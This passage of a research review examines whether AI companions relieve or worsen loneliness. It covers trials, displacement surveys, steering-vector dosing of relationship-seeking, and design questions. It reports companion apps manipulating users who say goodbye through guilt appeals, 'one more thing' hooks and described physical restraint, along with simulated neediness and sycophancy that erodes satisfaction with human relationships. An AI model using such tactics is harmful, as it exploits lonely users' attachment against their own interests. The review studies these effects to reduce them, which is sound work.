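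Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Therapeutic Potential of Social Chatbots in Alleviating Loneliness and Social Anxiety*, followed 176 South Korean students who used a popular chatbot, Luda Lee, for four weeks. Average loneliness fell from 27.97 to 26.39, or about 0.14 standard deviations, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the chatbot caused the fall. In Cachia and colleagues' trial, students on the waiting list improved by roughly twice as much in their first four weeks, without any app. The students in Kim and colleagues' study were also somewhat lonelier than typical Korean students at the start, so some of them would probably have moved back towards the average anyway.

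### Older adults

The evidence is thinner still for older people. In *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults*, Gou, Lefebvre and colleagues (2026) found only three randomised trials that measured loneliness, with 95 people receiving the technology and 95 in comparison groups. The pooled estimate was a medium-to-large reduction in loneliness (g = −0.67), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.57 to 1.23, so the data are reasonably compatible with anything from a very large reduction to a large increase.

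The interval is wide because there were only three trials and their results disagreed sharply. The trials also tested very different devices: a voice assistant, a care-home robot, and PARO, a robotic seal that responds to touch. None tested months of conversation with a modern companion such as Replika. Gou and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as low, and citing the −0.67 without the interval misuses it.

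The longer studies compare as follows.

| Study | People | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 676 adults | 1 week | Daily questionnaire only | Lower after each chat (d = 0.20), with no build-up |
| Li | 296 new students | 2 weeks | Human peer, or one-sentence journal | Fell only with the human peer |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 adults | 3 weeks | Word games | No significant difference |
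| Kim and colleagues | 176 students | 4 weeks | None | Fell by about 0.14 standard deviations |
| Cachia and colleagues | 486 students | 6 weeks | Waiting list | About 0.18 standard deviations lower with the app |
| Gou and colleagues | 190 older adults in 3 trials | 2 to 12 weeks | Varied | g = −0.67 (−2.57 to 1.23) |

Other experiments, such as Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI, compare one AI with another, so they don't test whether talking to an AI relieves loneliness more than not talking to one. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a scoping review, describes "emerging evidence" that companions reduce loneliness, but treats it as weaker than the evidence that structured therapy chatbots reduce symptoms.

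None of the randomised comparisons with students or general adults found that a chatbot made people lonelier than the alternative activity did. Warnings about loneliness come from other kinds of study, such as the year-long survey of Character.AI users in *Living with AI Companions* and *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026), which found that people who gave up AI for two weeks became slightly less lonely.

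### Why the results differ

Timing explains much of the apparent conflict between De Freitas and colleagues and Li. De Freitas and colleagues questioned people minutes after a chat, while Li compared participants' usual loneliness before and after two weeks. A companion that relieves loneliness for only an evening would produce both results. Li's finding that Sam eased negative mood fits this explanation, although negative mood is not the same as loneliness.

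One of De Freitas's two objections to Li's comparison was that Sam might not have remembered earlier conversations. But Li told Hepburn that the team had built a memory into Sam, so that it could bring up a barbecue a student had mentioned days earlier. Poor memory is therefore an unlikely explanation.

The other objection was that the paired students had met before they started texting. Petrova (2026) confirms in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that they met briefly in the laboratory, which may have helped them trust each other. An experiment with pairs who met only online could settle whether the meeting mattered. But even if it explains why the human partners did so well, it can't explain why two weeks with Sam did no more for loneliness than writing 14 sentences.

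Novelty may explain the unusually large drop in loneliness on the first day of the week-long experiment, but the later drops held steady. Over longer periods, people do seem to lose interest. Four weeks after Guingrich and Graziano's trial ended, only 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it, compared with 62% of the word-game players. But researchers had assigned the Replika users to the app, and people who seek out a companion may stay interested for longer.

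Sam's higher empathy scores are the hardest result to reconcile with the theory of feeling heard. Li's team used an AI model to rate about 2,000 daily conversations, and Sam scored well above the student partners on both empathy and engagement. If receiving empathy were enough to reduce loneliness for good, Sam should have done better than the student partners. But the ratings describe the messages, and a student can receive a sympathetic message without feeling understood by the sender.

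Li suspects that people also need to give care. Students showed less empathy towards Sam than towards a human partner, perhaps because they saw little point in comforting software. This guess is plausible, but nobody has tested it by experiment. It would be a poor reason to build companions that act needy, since some apps already use neediness to stop people leaving.

### Thirty people who said Replika kept them alive

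Average scores can hide rare but more important effects. Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024), in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots*, surveyed 1,006 students who had used Replika for more than a month. In answers to open questions, 30 of them (3%) volunteered that Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts or stopped them from attempting suicide.

Such reports show that some people experienced Replika as life-saving, and designers should take them seriously, but they do not prove that it saved thirty lives. Some of the students might have survived without it, by calling a friend or waiting for the crisis to pass. The survey also excluded anyone who had quit within a month and could not reach anyone who had died. It therefore had little chance of finding people whom Replika had failed, and there is no comparable figure for harm to weigh against the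 3%.

It is also unclear what helped the students. When Maples and colleagues collected their data in late 2021, Replika referred users who mentioned suicide to crisis lines, and clinical psychologists had written some of its replies. The students may have benefited from those features, from having something to talk to at any hour, or from both. A companion with different safeguards might not have the same effect.

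Even with these doubts, the thirty reports are a strong reason not to cut off existing users abruptly. Someone may die if a designer closes the service and the students were right, which is worse than keeping it open when they were mistaken and letting some people go on using a chatbot that helps them less than they think.

### The missing isolated users

Most of the students in that survey were lonely but not isolated. Ninety percent scored as lonely and 90% reported medium or high support from other people, so at least 80% must have been in both groups.

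None of the randomised trials in students or general adults recruited people because they were isolated. University students live among thousands of possible friends. Li's participants were not very lonely to begin with, so their loneliness scores had little room to fall. More than 60% of Guingrich and Graziano's participants were married, living with a partner or dating.

The closest we have to a trial in isolated people is one of the three trials that Gou and colleagues pooled. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes it as a 12-week study of 50 older adults who lived alone with chronic pain. Loneliness fell among those who received an enhanced set of voice-assistant routines. But the comparison group also used a voice assistant, twice a day, so we can't tell from the trial how lonely either group would have been without one. The same review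 describes a study of 291 older people living alone, in which frequent users of an AI smart speaker had become less lonely two months later. They weren't assigned to use it often, and those who were already feeling better may have talked to it more. Living alone is also only a rough sign of isolation, since some people who live alone see friends every day.

Lonelier people may respond differently to AI companions. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators*, randomly assigned 977 distressed Israeli students to an AI therapy programme, group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Very lonely students used the AI about twice as much as the least lonely ones, and lonelier students had larger reductions in anxiety. The trial did not test whether the AI made them less lonely. The programme also included structured exercises, and clinicians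 reviewed signs of acute distress, so the results may not carry over to an ordinary companion. Heavy use by the loneliest people could mean that the product helps them most, or that they are coming to depend on it.

The trials of companions also tested much less use than the widower's two hours. They asked participants to talk for ten or fifteen minutes a day, or to send a few messages. Nobody knows whether he gets more relief than they did, or gets the same relief early on and keeps talking out of habit.

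Elizabeth Dunn, the senior researcher on Li's study, told UBC News that companions might still be valuable for more isolated people, such as elderly adults. That is reasonable, because they would often otherwise be alone, and the people whom De Freitas and colleagues left alone for 15 minutes became lonelier. But human contact can also be arranged for isolated people. De Freitas and colleagues cite a four-week programme that reduced loneliness by having trained callers phone people for about ten minutes, two to five times a week. In Li's study, the researchers introduced the students to their texting partners.

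## Does using AI reduce contact with other people?

An AI companion that makes the widower less lonely each evening could still leave him lonelier after a year if he sees his sister less because of it. Trials of loneliness can't show whether this happens, because they mostly measured how people felt rather than whom they saw. Fewer studies have measured contact itself, and the best of them suggests that ordinary AI use slightly reduces contact with other people. It is much less certain whether using an AI companion for months does the same, and we know least about people who already have little contact.

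### Displacement, compensation and rehearsal

Displacement means that people spend time with an AI, or confide in it, when they would otherwise have turned to another person. Compensation means that people who already lack company use AI to make up for it. Rehearsal means that using AI leads to contact with other people, because users practise what they want to say or gain the confidence to say it. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, companion services implicitly promise something similar, such as "training" people for real relationships.

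The three hypotheses make different predictions.

| Hypothesis | Expected order of events | If people stop using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | AI use rises, then contact falls | Contact rises |
| Compensation | Loneliness rises or contact falls, then AI use rises | Contact stays about the same |
| Rehearsal | AI use rises, then contact rises | Contact falls |

All three could be true of one person. The widower may have started talking to the companion because his wife died, skipped his sister's dinner because talking to the companion was easier, and later used it to work out how to apologise to his sister.

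Displacement and compensation both predict that heavy users will have less contact with other people, so finding this pattern in a survey doesn't show which hypothesis is right. Researchers have to change people's AI use and measure what happens to that contact, or follow people over time and see which changes first.

Comparing social life before and after chatbots arrived would not work either, because people were already talking less. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the psychologist Valeria Pfeifer's analysis of audio recordings from 22 studies, in which more than 2,000 people wore recorders during their daily lives. The number of words people spoke per day fell by an average of 338 each year between 2005 and 2019, a total decline of 28% before ChatGPT was released in 2022.

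### Two weeks without AI

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, published in November 2026, describes the most direct test, an experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with the one-day group as the control. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

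Loneliness fell more in the two-week group than in the control group. The difference was a tenth of a standard deviation (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect. The two-week group also reported more in-person interactions (β = 0.18) and more social support (β = 0.10). In short daily questionnaires, they reported more interactions than the control group, and the gap widened over the two weeks. They did not work noticeably less.

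People saw somewhat more of each other and felt slightly less lonely, but their mood and general well-being did not change significantly.

Two weeks after the experiment, when everyone was free to use AI again, the difference in loneliness was −0.16. This doesn't show that the effect grew, because only 442 people answered the later survey and the researchers analysed it with a different statistical model. The two-week group also reported still using AI less than the control group, but the usage records some participants shared showed no significant difference.

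The experiment randomly assigned who would give up AI for longer, so it supports a causal conclusion for the people it studied. But participants knew what they had given up, and they reported their own loneliness and contact. In the control group, 26% dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, though the results were similar when the researchers adjusted for this. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, while the control group could earn about $6. If the money or a general wish to please the researchers had produced the result, mood would probably have improved too, but it did not.

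Participants' own accounts suggest how giving up AI led to more contact. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed, about 42% of answers described an improvement and about the same share described little or no change. Some people had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking an AI. Others had spent less time on their devices or felt more present in conversation. People who were socialising more after one week also tended to be less lonely at the end, but this is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did not randomly assign people to socialise.

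When people gave up AI, their loneliness fell by similar amounts whatever their daily use, but it fell more among those who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. If AI made people lonelier simply by taking hours they would otherwise spend together, the heaviest daily users should have gained most from giving it up. Perhaps longer use leads to a habit of not asking other people for things, which takes months to form and doesn't depend on how long each session lasts. This is only a guess, because early adopters of ChatGPT may differ from later ones in other ways.

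The experiment does not test what happens when someone loses a companion. Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity, a fifth had never used AI socially, and only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships or personal reflection. Most people were therefore giving up a tool, whereas someone who gives up a companion also loses its company, which could make them lonelier. Some participants asked their relatives for recipes, but an isolated person may have no relatives to ask. The study also accepted only people who would give up AI for $40 a week, so it probably missed those most attached to it.

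The experiment is therefore not evidence that closing the widower's account would send him back to his sister. But it does raise a problem for designers who want AI to help with tasks without acting as a friend, because such a system can still displace contact with other people. A man who asks an AI about his invoices might otherwise have phoned a former colleague, and the call might have turned into a chat.

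### A month of personal conversations

Displacement can also occur when someone sees his friends as often as before but stops telling them about anything that matters to him. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment on displacement, a four-week trial with 981 people by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They randomly varied the form of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) and the type of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), then measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use.

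None of these four outcomes differed significantly between the kinds of chatbot or conversation people were assigned. People who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. But the trial didn't randomly assign how much people used it, so it can't show whether heavy use made them worse off or whether people who were already struggling used it more.

The trial also had no group without a chatbot. If five minutes a day with ChatGPT reduced everyone's contact with other people by the same amount, comparing the groups would not show it.

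*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same trial to examine a different question, whether participants would rather confide in a person or an AI. Participants were asked at the start and end of the trial. At first they preferred humans, and their preferences changed over the 28 days.

| Assigned conversations | Preference for a human | Preference for an AI |
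|---|---|---|
| Personal | Down 10.3% | Up 11.6% |
| Open-ended | Down 5.4% | Up 9.5% |
| Non-personal | Little change | Little change |

Random assignment makes this good evidence that talking to an AI about personal matters caused the shift. Growing fonder of ChatGPT through daily use is unlikely to explain it, because people who discussed non-personal topics did not change in the same way. The researchers had not instructed the chatbot to give emotional support, so the ordinary behaviour of a general-purpose assistant was enough to produce the shift.

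It is less clear how much the shift matters. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that preference differs from behaviour, and the original analysis found no significant difference between the groups in how much they socialised. Preferences may change first and contact decline later, in which case four weeks was too short to see the decline. Or people may have learned that AI was better at these conversations than they had expected, and gone on seeing their friends as before. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

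Shi and colleagues think the first is more likely because of what they call path dependence, in which earlier choices influence later ones. Someone who confides in a colleague and gets a warm reply will probably confide in that colleague again. People may return to an AI even more readily because it is available at any hour and never tired or distracted, so going back to people comes to seem like more trouble. Confiding also helps people become close, so someone who stops doing it may lose a friendship that would otherwise have deepened. The argument is plausible, but the trial lasted 28 days, which is too short to test for effects that develop over months or years.

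### Drifting into emotional use

Many people start using an AI for emotional support without deciding to. Shi and colleagues compare the process to making friends at work, where two people cooperate on a task until one mentions something personal. For example, a worker asks an AI to help with a tense email and ends up complaining about a colleague, or a patient preparing questions for a doctor tells the AI that she is frightened. The AI replies sympathetically, and next time the user may bring up the worry without needing help with a task.

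Shi and colleagues cite an analysis of a Reddit community for people with AI companions, which suggests that many members had not been looking for one. But everyone who posts there already has a companion, so the analysis can't show how often routine use leads to a bond. Most people who ask AI for help with tasks such as writing an email may never form one.

*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI. Only 11.8% said companionship was their main reason for using it, but 51% described their chatbot with words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner". Some of that language may come from role-play, since a person who writes a love story with a chatbot might call it a boyfriend without feeling any attachment.

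*Living with AI Companions* surveyed Character.AI users and followed them for an average of 12 months. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots at the end, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. People who used chatbots intensively at the start were also more likely to use them for companionship and confide in them a year later, even after the researchers accounted for how much they already did so. This is consistent with use gradually becoming more personal, but people who were going to become attached anyway may have used chatbots more from the start.

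Designers will find it hard to identify companion users at sign-up because the way people use an AI can change over time. Someone may open an account to get help with spreadsheets and be confiding in the AI every night months later.

### Which comes first, AI use or loneliness?

Experiments have lasted weeks, so evidence about longer periods comes from surveys. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the US, Britain, Canada and Australia four times over a year. They measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation and with a broader scale of social connection, on which people's scores tend to be more stable.

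On the single question, people who felt more isolated went on to use chatbots more for company, and people whose use increased felt more isolated four months later. On the broader scale, people who felt less connected also went on to use chatbots more, but greater use did not significantly predict feeling less connected.

This survey therefore supports compensation more firmly than harm from chatbot use, because compensation appeared on both measures. Dunn told the Association for Psychological Science that one wouldn't expect a chatbot to reshape someone's "whole self-image", so an effect might reasonably show up only on the more changeable measure. That could be right, but a single question is also less reliable than a scale. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution about strong conclusions.

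The survey can't establish cause in either direction. Knowing which change came first rules out some explanations, but not that something else caused both. For example, a failing marriage might lead a man to start using a chatbot in March and to feel more isolated in July. The survey is also only indirect evidence about displacement, because it measured how isolated people felt, not how often they saw other people.

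*Living with AI Companions*, the year-long study of Character.AI users, found that people who used chatbots more intensively, confided in them more or used them for companionship spent less time with others in person. These links were modest (β = −0.14 to −0.17). People who spent less time with others also reported lower well-being, and this accounted for much of the connection between chatbot use and well-being.

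The study is weaker evidence of displacement than its length suggests. The researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, when they also measured current chatbot use, so they can't show that anyone's contact fell during the year. Heavy users might have been seeing few people all along, as compensation predicts.

The study also lost 63% of its participants, going from 1,182 people to 439. Much of this loss was unrelated to chatbots, since more than half of the original group had stopped using the website where the researchers recruited them. But heavier users and people with higher well-being were less likely to return. If happy heavy users were especially likely to drop out, the remaining participants would make heavy use look worse than it was. The researchers statistically corrected for dropout, which reduces this problem but can't remove it entirely. The study is a good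 reason to investigate displacement further, but it does not establish that companions cause it.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed people only once, so their study can't establish cause either. Its results do fit compensation in one respect, since people with fewer close relatives and friends were more likely to use Character.AI mainly for companionship and confided in it more. But network size, age, gender, relationship status and time on the service together accounted for only about 3% of the variation in who used chatbots mainly for companionship. Single people were slightly less likely to do so than people in relationships, which is the opposite of what we would expect from compensation.

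A randomised trial with a dedicated companion would be more informative than any of these surveys. In the three-week Replika trial, the app had no significant overall effect on people's relationships. This is only mildly reassuring, because ten minutes a day with a chatbot would take little time away from other people anyway.

### Practising with an AI

The evidence for rehearsal is more limited, but it includes an experiment. Maheshka, Folk and Dunn asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half then used an AI to prepare for it, while the other half talked to an AI about something unrelated. The Association for Psychological Science reports that those who had practised were more likely to have the real conversation.

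Because both groups used AI, the difference must have come from what they did with it. Dunn thinks practising mainly helped people work out how to begin. The experiment also addressed the worry that practising with an always agreeable partner will make real people seem disappointing. Participants who had practised did not rate the real conversation any worse, even when it went differently from the practice.

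This is good evidence that an AI can help someone start a particular conversation, but it doesn't show that months of companionship make people more sociable, because the participants were preparing for one exchange with someone they already knew. An isolated user may have no such person in mind. The widower has his sister, and if he asked his AI companion to help him tell her why her dinners are hard for him, he would be using it much as the participants did.

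The same product might therefore increase or reduce contact, depending on how people use it. Someone practising a conversation eventually has to stop and go and talk to a person, while someone using it for company has no natural stopping point and may spend the evening on it until it is too late to phone anyone.

### Who is affected most?

The effects probably depend on how many close relationships a user already has. On one account, companions supplement the relationships of well-connected people, who might talk to a chatbot after their friends have gone to bed, but replace human contact for isolated people, who might talk to it instead of calling their one friend. If so, the benefits would go mainly to the people who need them least.

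Zhang and colleagues (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026) conclude that chatbots may add to an existing social network but can't effectively substitute for one. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes a possible vicious circle in which people with few contacts are drawn to intense use, which then reduces their contact further. It also states that intense use among people with small networks was associated with poor well-being.

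The study's numbers do not support that last statement. On average, people who used Character.AI more intensively reported higher well-being, and the link was stronger among those with smaller networks. If N is the size of someone's network, measured in standard deviations above or below the average, the paper's model gives the following link between intensity of use and well-being:

0.25 − 0.11 × N

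Among people whose networks are one standard deviation smaller than average (N = −1), the link between intensity of use and well-being is 0.36, so intense users tended to report better well-being than light users. The link is weaker, at 0.14, for people whose networks are one standard deviation larger than average (N = 1).

Zhang and colleagues interpret the same result differently. Having a large social network went with a smaller advantage in well-being among intense chatbot users than among less intense users, and they suggest that heavy use may weaken the benefit people get from their friends. The result is equally consistent with intense use making up for some of what people with few friends lack. A survey taken at one point in time can't show which explanation, displacement or compensation, is correct.

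Zhang and colleagues found that people who used chatbots mainly for company reported lower well-being than people who used the service just as intensively for other reasons (β = −0.48). The gap was wider among those who used it heavily or confided in it a lot. But there was no evidence that the gap was wider or narrower for people with small networks. Chatbot companionship did not appear to make up for having few friends or to harm isolated people more than others.

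*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* reports a more favourable result from a survey of 427 people aged 60 or over in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. The 168 who used AI for company were less lonely than non-users of similar age, health and living arrangements. The difference was largest among the least socially connected people. It was 1.61 points on the three-question UCLA loneliness scale for someone less connected than three-quarters of the sample, and 0.67 points for someone more connected than three-quarters.

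One would expect the opposite if companions mainly benefited people who already had plenty of company. But the survey can't show that AI made anyone less lonely, because the participants were not a random sample and the researchers questioned them only once. Lonely people who had tried a companion and found it useless would probably have given it up, and would then appear among the lonelier non-users. The survey also can't show whether users had begun to see less of their families.

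The two surveys conflict less than they first appear to. The Guangzhou survey compared people who used AI for company with people who didn't, while Zhang and colleagues compared Character.AI users with one another. Three-quarters of the Character.AI users were 35 or younger. A companion may help a housebound woman of 80 whose friends have died, but do nothing for a 22-year-old who could be meeting people.

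Dependence may matter more than whether someone uses a companion at all. Among the Guangzhou users, those who became upset when the AI was unavailable, or who found it hard to limit their use, were lonelier, even compared with people who used it equally often and were equally well connected. Loneliness could cause dependence as easily as the reverse. Even so, designers may learn more about whether a user is in trouble from how he reacts to a night without the companion than from how many hours he spends with it.

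None of these studies measured how social contact changes over time for people who have very little of it. Someone with almost no social life can't lose many hours of it to an AI companion, so an average across such people might show almost no displacement. But if the widower sees only his sister, once a month, then skipping her dinner removes all of his company for that month, while someone with many friends could miss the same dinner and hardly notice.

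## Can an AI companion be made safer while people keep using it?

A needle exchange reduces the risk of infection without requiring people to stop using drugs. Whether designers can make AI companions safer in a similar way depends on what causes the harms. Raedler, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *AI Companions Are Not the Solution to Loneliness*, argue that many of these harms are foreseeable and preventable results of technical choices. If so, the widower could keep talking to his companion for two hours a night without the features that make it risky. Experiments support this view for some features, such as pleading with users who say goodbye, but much less clearly for the companion's warmth.

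### Relationship-seeking in measured doses

The most precise evidence concerns relationship-seeking behaviour, which Kirk and colleagues varied in small steps, as a pharmacologist varies a dose. They used a steering vector. A language model represents a conversation as long lists of numbers at each of its layers. The researchers took an openly available model, Llama-3.1-70B, and thousands of paired replies, one inviting a personal bond and the other avoiding it. From these they trained a list of numbers, v, that makes the first kind of reply more likely when it is added to the model's own numbers, h, at one layer. The steered model works with

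h + λv

where λ sets the strength. At λ = 1 the model is warm and talks about itself, at 0 it behaves as usual, and at −1 it is cold and formal.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them with a request. When simulated users asked for a change of style, such as talking like close friends, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. The instructed models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may shift less. Still, a company that relies on an instruction to keep its companion reserved should check whether a lonely user can undo it by asking.

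In the main trial, the 2,028 British adults from the survey of AI use signed up to talk to one of five versions of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people talked to the AI once and answered questions a month later. The researchers also randomly assigned people to discuss personal or political topics, with an AI that either remembered earlier conversations or did not.

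People rated the relationship-seeking versions about 7 points out of 100 more engaging and about 5 points more likeable, but no more helpful. The versions' appeal, people's attachment to them and people's interest in having an AI companion in future all peaked at λ = 0.5 and were lower at full strength.

Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at full strength to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people feel at robots that look almost human. Effusive emotion and claims of a lived past may go beyond what users will accept from software. This comparison is plausible, but the trials did not test it. Garbled writing probably doesn't explain the drop, because a separate test with 297 people found that steering barely affected the coherence of replies.

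### Liking it less, wanting it more

In the first session, the relationship-seeking versions were 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as people tired of the relationship-seeking versions and slowly came to like the others.

Their attachment did not fade, even as they felt less understood by the AI. The researchers measured separation distress by asking people each week how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. It was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions. It also rose over the month in every group, and slightly faster with those versions. Addiction researchers describe a similar split between "liking" something and "wanting" it.

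This is an early sign of dependence at most. The measure was a single statement, and most of the rise came in the last week, when the paid study was ending. But the end of the payments can't explain why distress was higher with the warmer versions, because every group was losing the same income.

Over the month, about 23% of people came to want the AI more while liking it less. For every 23 people who talked to a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one extra person showed this pattern. When the conversations were also about personal matters, as they usually are with a companion, there was one extra person for every 11.

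The warmer versions improved mood slightly more right after a conversation, but this advantage shrank over the month. After four weeks, emotional health was the same with warm and cold versions (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which combined loneliness and connectedness, did not differ significantly either (0.04, from −0.02 to 0.10). Both intervals are narrow enough to rule out even a small effect. Reducing the warmth therefore removed no lasting benefit that the researchers could detect in this general sample.

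### Choosing a dose

A moderate level of relationship-seeking produced the strongest attachment in this trial, so a company that toned down an effusive companion from λ = 1 to λ = 0.5 could make its users more attached. Ordinary products are already close to that level, since the typical model released in 2025 was about as relationship-seeking as the steered model at λ = 0.28.

The coldest setting isn't clearly right either. Of the people who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end of the study, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. In the earlier loneliness experiments, a formal assistant gave about a quarter of the momentary relief that a caring companion did. Some users will also leave a companion they find cold for a warmer, less safe one, and the safer product can't reduce harm for people who have stopped using it.

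On this evidence, a harm-reduction design should start somewhere between λ = −0.5 and the model's usual behaviour. Attachment is weaker there than at its peak, and the cooler versions were just as helpful. Designers should expect most complaints in the first few weeks, before people come to like the companion. The uncertainty is greatest for isolated users, because Kirk and colleagues studied a cross-section of the public, many of whom could get warmth elsewhere.

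### Letting people leave

Manipulative farewells are easier to deal with. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six popular apps. The researchers had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion and then said goodbye, and they collected 200 replies from each app.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
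|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Summaries of this audit differ. De Freitas's later review counts only five platforms, apparently leaving out Flourish, which had no manipulative replies. The paper's abstract gives the rate as 43%, but its detailed counts come to 37.4% across the five apps other than Flourish. De Freitas has a financial stake in Flourish, so someone independent should check its result. Even without Flourish, the audit suggests that a companion app doesn't need these tactics, since Chai used them less than a quarter as often as PolyBuzz.

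Manipulative replies to a user's goodbye keep people talking longer. In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies, five of them manipulative. People who received a plain goodbye stayed for 16 seconds on average, while those who were told "before you go, I want to say one more thing" stayed for 98. The other four manipulative replies, which included a guilt appeal and a description of grabbing the user's arm, also kept people longer than the plain goodbye.

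Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, and anger explained some of the extra messages people sent after each of the five replies. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations the researchers read, users said again that they wanted to leave. Many were polite, including one who offered to come back after eight that evening.

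An extra minute is a small harm, and the experiment doesn't show what happens when a companion uses the tactic every night for a year. But users seem to lose nothing without it. In a second experiment, people who got the "one more thing" reply expected no more enjoyment from continuing than people who got a plain goodbye.

Competition between companies may not stop companions from manipulating users who try to leave. When De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people a single parting exchange, pleading and physical restraint made them more inclined to abandon the app. The "one more thing" reply, which had kept people longest, did not. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an event page about this research, adds that curiosity has less effect on people who notice the manipulation. Warnings might therefore help, but having the companion say goodbye would be simpler.

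### Companions that seem to need care

Simulated distress may affect people more strongly if they already have a bond with a companion. De Freitas's explanation draws on attachment theory, which distinguishes the urge to seek comfort from the urge to give it. A companion that comforts the widower appeals to the first urge. If it also tells him it will be lonely without him, it appeals to the second and gives him another reason to stay. On this account, companions displace human contact partly because users give software the care they would have given to people.

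De Freitas predicts that if researchers strengthen people's attachment to a companion, for example through repeated conversations, they will stay longer when it pleads with them not to leave. De Freitas also predicts that feelings of responsibility or guilt towards the AI will help explain why some users withdraw from other people, even after researchers account for how much comfort those users seek from it.

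No one has properly tested either prediction. In the farewell experiment, guilt explained none of the extra time, and the plea "I exist solely for you" kept people for less time than any other tactic. That counts slightly against the theory, but these people had known the companion for only 15 minutes. The researchers also compared 5 minutes of prior conversation with 15 and found no difference, but they used the "one more thing" reply, which isn't a plea for care.

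Other evidence suggests that people do feel an urge to care for machines. Knox and colleagues describe an experiment in which people were more likely to leave a robot switched on if it had objected fearfully to being turned off, and many gave compassion as their reason. They also quote a Replika user who worried about what would happen to the companion if the conversations stopped.

In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. Some users felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the AI was artificial. The posts can't show how common this is, but they suggest that reminding users they are talking to software won't be enough. Designers also have to remove the AI's expressions of need. Knox and colleagues suggest replies such as "I don't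 experience distress when offline". They would make an exception for products such as AI pets, which people use because they want to look after them, if the benefit clearly outweighs the harm.

### Disagreeing with the user

Sycophancy can harm users even if they are free to leave. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which a single sycophantic conversation made people's political views more extreme or made them less willing to consider their own part in a conflict. The paper itself examines what happens to people's relationships over several weeks.

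In the main trial, 1,364 Americans were assigned to a sycophantic AI that affirmed their views, one that stayed neutral, one that challenged them, or no AI. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, d = 0.20), but they did not spend less time with other people. A study that measured only time spent with others would have missed this effect, because someone like the widower could go to his sister's dinners as often as before and enjoy them less.

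The researchers think people were comparing the AI with their friends. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction. A separate experiment with 592 people found something similar after one conversation. Those who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend, partner or relative understand them (d = 0.18), and they felt less need to talk the matter through further (d = 0.26).

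The researchers also tested whether the AI might instead turn people against the friends they complained about. Among another 1,099 people, one sycophantic conversation did not make them blame the other person more. The effect on satisfaction still needs to be replicated, because it is small and the researchers had registered it in advance as an exploratory measure.

The neutral AI is one safer design because it offers several perspectives without taking a side, but users may not want it. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. A company that makes its companion more candid may lose some users, although nearly half of the participants preferred one of the other two versions.

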